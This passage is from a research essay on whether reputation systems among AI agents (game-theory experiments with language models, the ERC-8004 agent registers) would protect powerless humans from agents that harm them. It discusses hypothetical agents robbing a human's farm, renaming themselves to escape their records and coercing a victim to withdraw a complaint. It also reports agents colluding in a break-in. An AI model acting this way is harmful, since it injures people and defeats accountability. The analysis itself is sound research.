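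Reasoning models were the most responsive to incentives. In games with a known last round, where helping doesn't benefit the helper, they mostly refused to help even when everyone could gossip, while some of the chat models went on helping. The reasoning models also helped less when later payoffs counted for less. More capable agents would probably shun an agent that robbed humans if their peers rewarded them for it, and not otherwise, which fits the convention view. A test by Zhu and colleagues, which replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, also gives this view some support. Cooperation fell sharply unless the researchers told the agents that 1 was good, so the agents could use a reputation only once they agreed on what it meant.

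*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, openly available models on one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each opponent had a public score between −5 and 5, which rose by one each time it cooperated and fell by one each time it defected. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and models trained mainly to follow instructions did so 37 points more often. When the models knew that future opponents would see their choice, reasoning models cooperated 12 points more often and the others 4 points more often. When nobody would see, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with a perfect 5 than against those with a 4, perhaps because the most trusting partners are the easiest to exploit.

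A score of this kind doesn't show whom an agent has wronged. Suppose A has kept faith with five peers and robbed five humans. A gets 0 if the score counts everyone and 5 if it counts only peers. An observer that sees only the 0 can't discount the robberies. If the score counted everyone, agents would therefore have to treat humans well to protect their reputation with peers. But observers who cared only about their own contracts would do better with separate scores for peers and humans, so they would have reason to demand them.

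The OpenAI agents that cooperated in breaking into an outside company's systems in July 2026 are a poor test of reputation among strangers, because near-identical copies can predict one another's behavior without it. B, however, doesn't know what sort of agent A is.

### What conduct the models approve of

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players' conduct in a game in which three players each decide whether to pay into a pool. The pool grows and the players share it equally. The researchers told the models which players had good reputations and what one player had done, then asked whether to approve. They repeated each case 50 times and called the two actions X and Y to avoid words such as "cooperate" that invite approval.

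Both models approved of paying in and disapproved of refusing, with few exceptions, whatever the other players' reputations. This helps humans in one way, because an observer that ignores who was harmed would treat the robbery of a human like any other robbery. But it would also disapprove of anyone who refused to help an offender, and would lower B's standing if B shunned A over the farm. The norm that protects humans depends on agents being willing to shun offenders, so observers this forgiving would undermine it.

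When the researchers explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and keep out free-riders, the models became more willing to approve of refusing help to players with bad reputations, mainly when both of the other players had one. This makes enforcement possible but puts the powerless at risk. A player in this game gets a bad reputation chiefly by not contributing, and a human in the hard case has nothing to contribute. If agents judged her by this rule, they could refuse to help her and keep their good standing. If contributing were the only way to repair her reputation, she could never do so. Vanderschraaf's game avoids this by treating members that are always inactive as innocent, and agents would need the same exception.

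The mathematical part of the study suggests a greater risk. Wei and colleagues found 128 norms for three players that keep cooperation stable even when the pool hardly grows, and they summarise the norms' shared rule as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player in good standing contributes when both others are in good standing and stops when exactly one is not. Under such a norm, one human in bad standing would end cooperation in any group that included her, so agents would have strong reason to exclude her. The two language models followed this rule in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues count that as a weakness because free-riders could exploit it, but it may make humans who cannot contribute safer.

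### Whose account observers believe

A victim who can report what happened is still at a disadvantage if observers discount her report. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, where a human had described one item and a language model had described the other. The models tended to choose the item that a model had described. If this preference extends to complaints, A's explanation of why it took the farm's output might persuade B more than the woman's account.

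She could avoid this by asking an AI system to write her complaint, since the preference seems to be for how the text reads, not who sent it. It is also only a preference among descriptions of goods. B would have more to lose by believing the wrong account of a robbery, and could check the account against the grid's records.

### What reputation systems for agents record

Developers are already building public registers in which agents can look one another up, though for a much narrower purpose than the grid's records. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for such registers on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that no single party controls). It keeps separate lists of agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks on their work. In this first draft, only registered agents could take part, and an agent that accepted a task had to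 authorise its client to give feedback. The woman with the solar farm could not have reported A, because she is neither an agent nor A's client, and A would be very unlikely to authorise her.

A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, allows human clients but still requires the agent's authorisation. Feedback consists of a score from 0 to 100, two optional tags that developers can use as they like, and an optional file for details such as the task, the skill involved and proof of payment. No part of it is specifically for reporting whether the agent harmed anyone else along the way. If A robbed the farm and used the power to deliver B's computing capacity on time, B could give A 100.

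The current software no longer requires the authorisation. docs.rs' *erc8004 0.3.4*, the documentation for a programming library, describes feedback as a number, two tags and a reference to the service used. According to a guide by Quicknode (2026), a company that sells access to blockchains, the register records whoever sends the feedback as the client. The woman could therefore now file a complaint if she had an Ethereum account and could pay the fee, but the register would list her as one of A's customers.

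Observers might never read her complaint. Anyone can open any number of accounts and use them to praise or attack an agent. Ethereum warns that this can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and expects observers to filter feedback by who gave it. A sensible filter would remove an account like hers, which has never reviewed anyone and has nothing to sell. A could post a reply, and anyone could label her complaint as spam. She could also revoke it, and an agent strong enough to take her farm may be strong enough to make her do so, though the ledger would still show that the complaint had existed.

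In an online discussion of the *ERC-8004* standard, one developer said it lacked incident reporting. A list of incidents would be a natural place to record harm to people who aren't anyone's customers, but it would need to accept reports from the powerless without letting in thousands of fake ones.

So far agents have made little use of the register to judge each other. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David, 2026) covers roughly the register's first four months on Ethereum's main network, from January to June 2026. About 95% of the registered agents had no clients, ordinary accounts gave most of the feedback, and agents rarely rated other agents. The source is a forum post, and OB-David notes that other, cheaper networks have more activity. Still, the findings suggest that agents haven't yet settled on a norm for judging one another, and that the registers' designers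 can still influence what that norm counts.

### When the record belongs to a name

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that reputation can work for language-model agents. They argue that a person's reputation follows them because each person has one body, which lasts, remembers and suffers. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools and stored memories, and its operator can change any of these without changing its name. An operator can also easily replace a bad name with a new one, or copy a trusted agent and alter the copy. A record that A robbed the farm would then be attached to a name that A no longer used.

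In the simplified game from the convention view, an agent's good standing was worth 18, enough to deter it from taking a farm worth 10. But if the agent can come back under a new name that starts in good standing, it can take the farm and lose nothing. Its peers could respond by refusing to help any newcomer for a while. Over two rounds without help, a newcomer would lose 4.5 + 4.05, or about 8.6, which is less than the farm is worth, so the refusal would have to last three rounds, for a loss of about 12.2. Honest newcomers would lose just as much, and the peers would have to keep refusing even though they would benefit from helping some of them.

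Hu and colleagues also argue that punishment can't teach an agent anything, because its model doesn't change between conversations and its memory is easy to wipe. But even if A can't learn, B can use A's past conduct to predict its future conduct, as long as nobody has changed A in the meantime. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents with unchanging models behaved better once they knew that gossip would affect them. The objection from Hu and colleagues is strongest for today's agents, because their operators routinely replace parts of them. It would be weaker for the agents Assadi expects, which would have lasting goals and hold property under one name, because they would lose something valuable by abandoning that name.

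Hu and colleagues recommend relying on rules that constrain agents in advance, constant monitoring and automatic intervention, rather than on reputation. They would also tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change resets its reputation. This would make B's inference from the farm more reliable, but it would not settle whether the farm belongs in the record. If monitoring became good enough to guarantee A's conduct towards B, B would have no more reason to look at the farm than if it could read A's code.

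### The missing experiment

None of these experiments with language models varied what kind of victim an agent had harmed. Zhu and colleagues used only fellow agents, the scores in the study by Jung and colleagues didn't identify anyone, and Wei and colleagues changed the other players' reputations but not what kind of players they were. No published study seems to have compared observers' reactions to harm against humans and against AI agents while also varying whether the victim could retaliate.

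Such a study would be simple to run. A language-model agent, the observer, reads a record of how another agent, A, behaved when it could take points from a third party. A takes the points in half of the records and leaves them alone in the other half. The researchers also vary whether the third party is a human or an AI agent, and whether it could have taken points from A in return. The observer then plays the trust game that Jordan and Hoffman's group used with people, and decides how much to send A. The researchers measure how much more the observer sends when A left the points alone than when A took them.

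The records have to include good treatment as well as bad, because the other party's power mostly affects what good treatment reveals. In the signalling example with 300 agents, the chance that A was trustworthy was 0.80 if A spared a powerless party and 0.10 if it didn't. Suppose the other party can retaliate, and trustworthy agents spare it 95% of the time, while exploitative agents, out of fear, spare it 70% of the time. The chance that A is trustworthy is then 0.40 if A spares it and 0.08 if it doesn't. The gap is 0.32, compared with 0.70 for the powerless party, so an observer reasoning this way should react about twice as strongly to how A treated the powerless party.

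Observers that excluded some parties would show a different pattern:

| Whom A could take from | Observers read character from any victim | Observers count only parties with power | Observers count only AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerless human | Strong reaction | None | None |
| A human who could retaliate | Weaker reaction | Some reaction | None |
| A powerless AI agent | Strong reaction | None | Strong reaction |
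| An AI agent that could retaliate | Weaker reaction | Some reaction | Weaker reaction |

The last two columns are both versions of the exclusion view, which leaves open whether agents would exclude the powerless or everyone who isn't an AI. The difference matters to agents that expect to become obsolete, since only the second rule would protect them.

Two additions would test the other views. After reading A's record, the observer could play the trust game with an agent that had no part in the robbery. If it sends that agent less too, it fears a precedent, because an observer that only distrusted A's character would have no reason to treat anyone else differently. The researchers could also tell some observers that most agents ignore how others treat humans, and tell other observers that most agents take it into account. A large difference between these groups would favour the convention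 view.

Current models would probably react strongly to harm against humans, because developers train them to condemn it. Their reaction would show the effect of training under human control, but would be weak evidence of how agents would react if humans no longer controlled their training. Researchers could get slightly better evidence by comparing models that have had more and less of this training, and by giving observers a real stake in judging the other agent correctly.

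Researchers could also let observers play many rounds of the trust game and learn from how much A and others return. In some runs, agents that robbed humans would cheat in the game more often than others, and in other runs they would be as honest as everyone else. An observer that keeps refusing to trust robbers in the second kind of run is following a norm or expressing a preference, and it earns less as a result. If it starts trusting them, it cared about the robbery only as evidence of whether they would cheat. Observers like that would give A a reason to spare the farm only as long as agents that rob humans are also more likely to cheat their peers.
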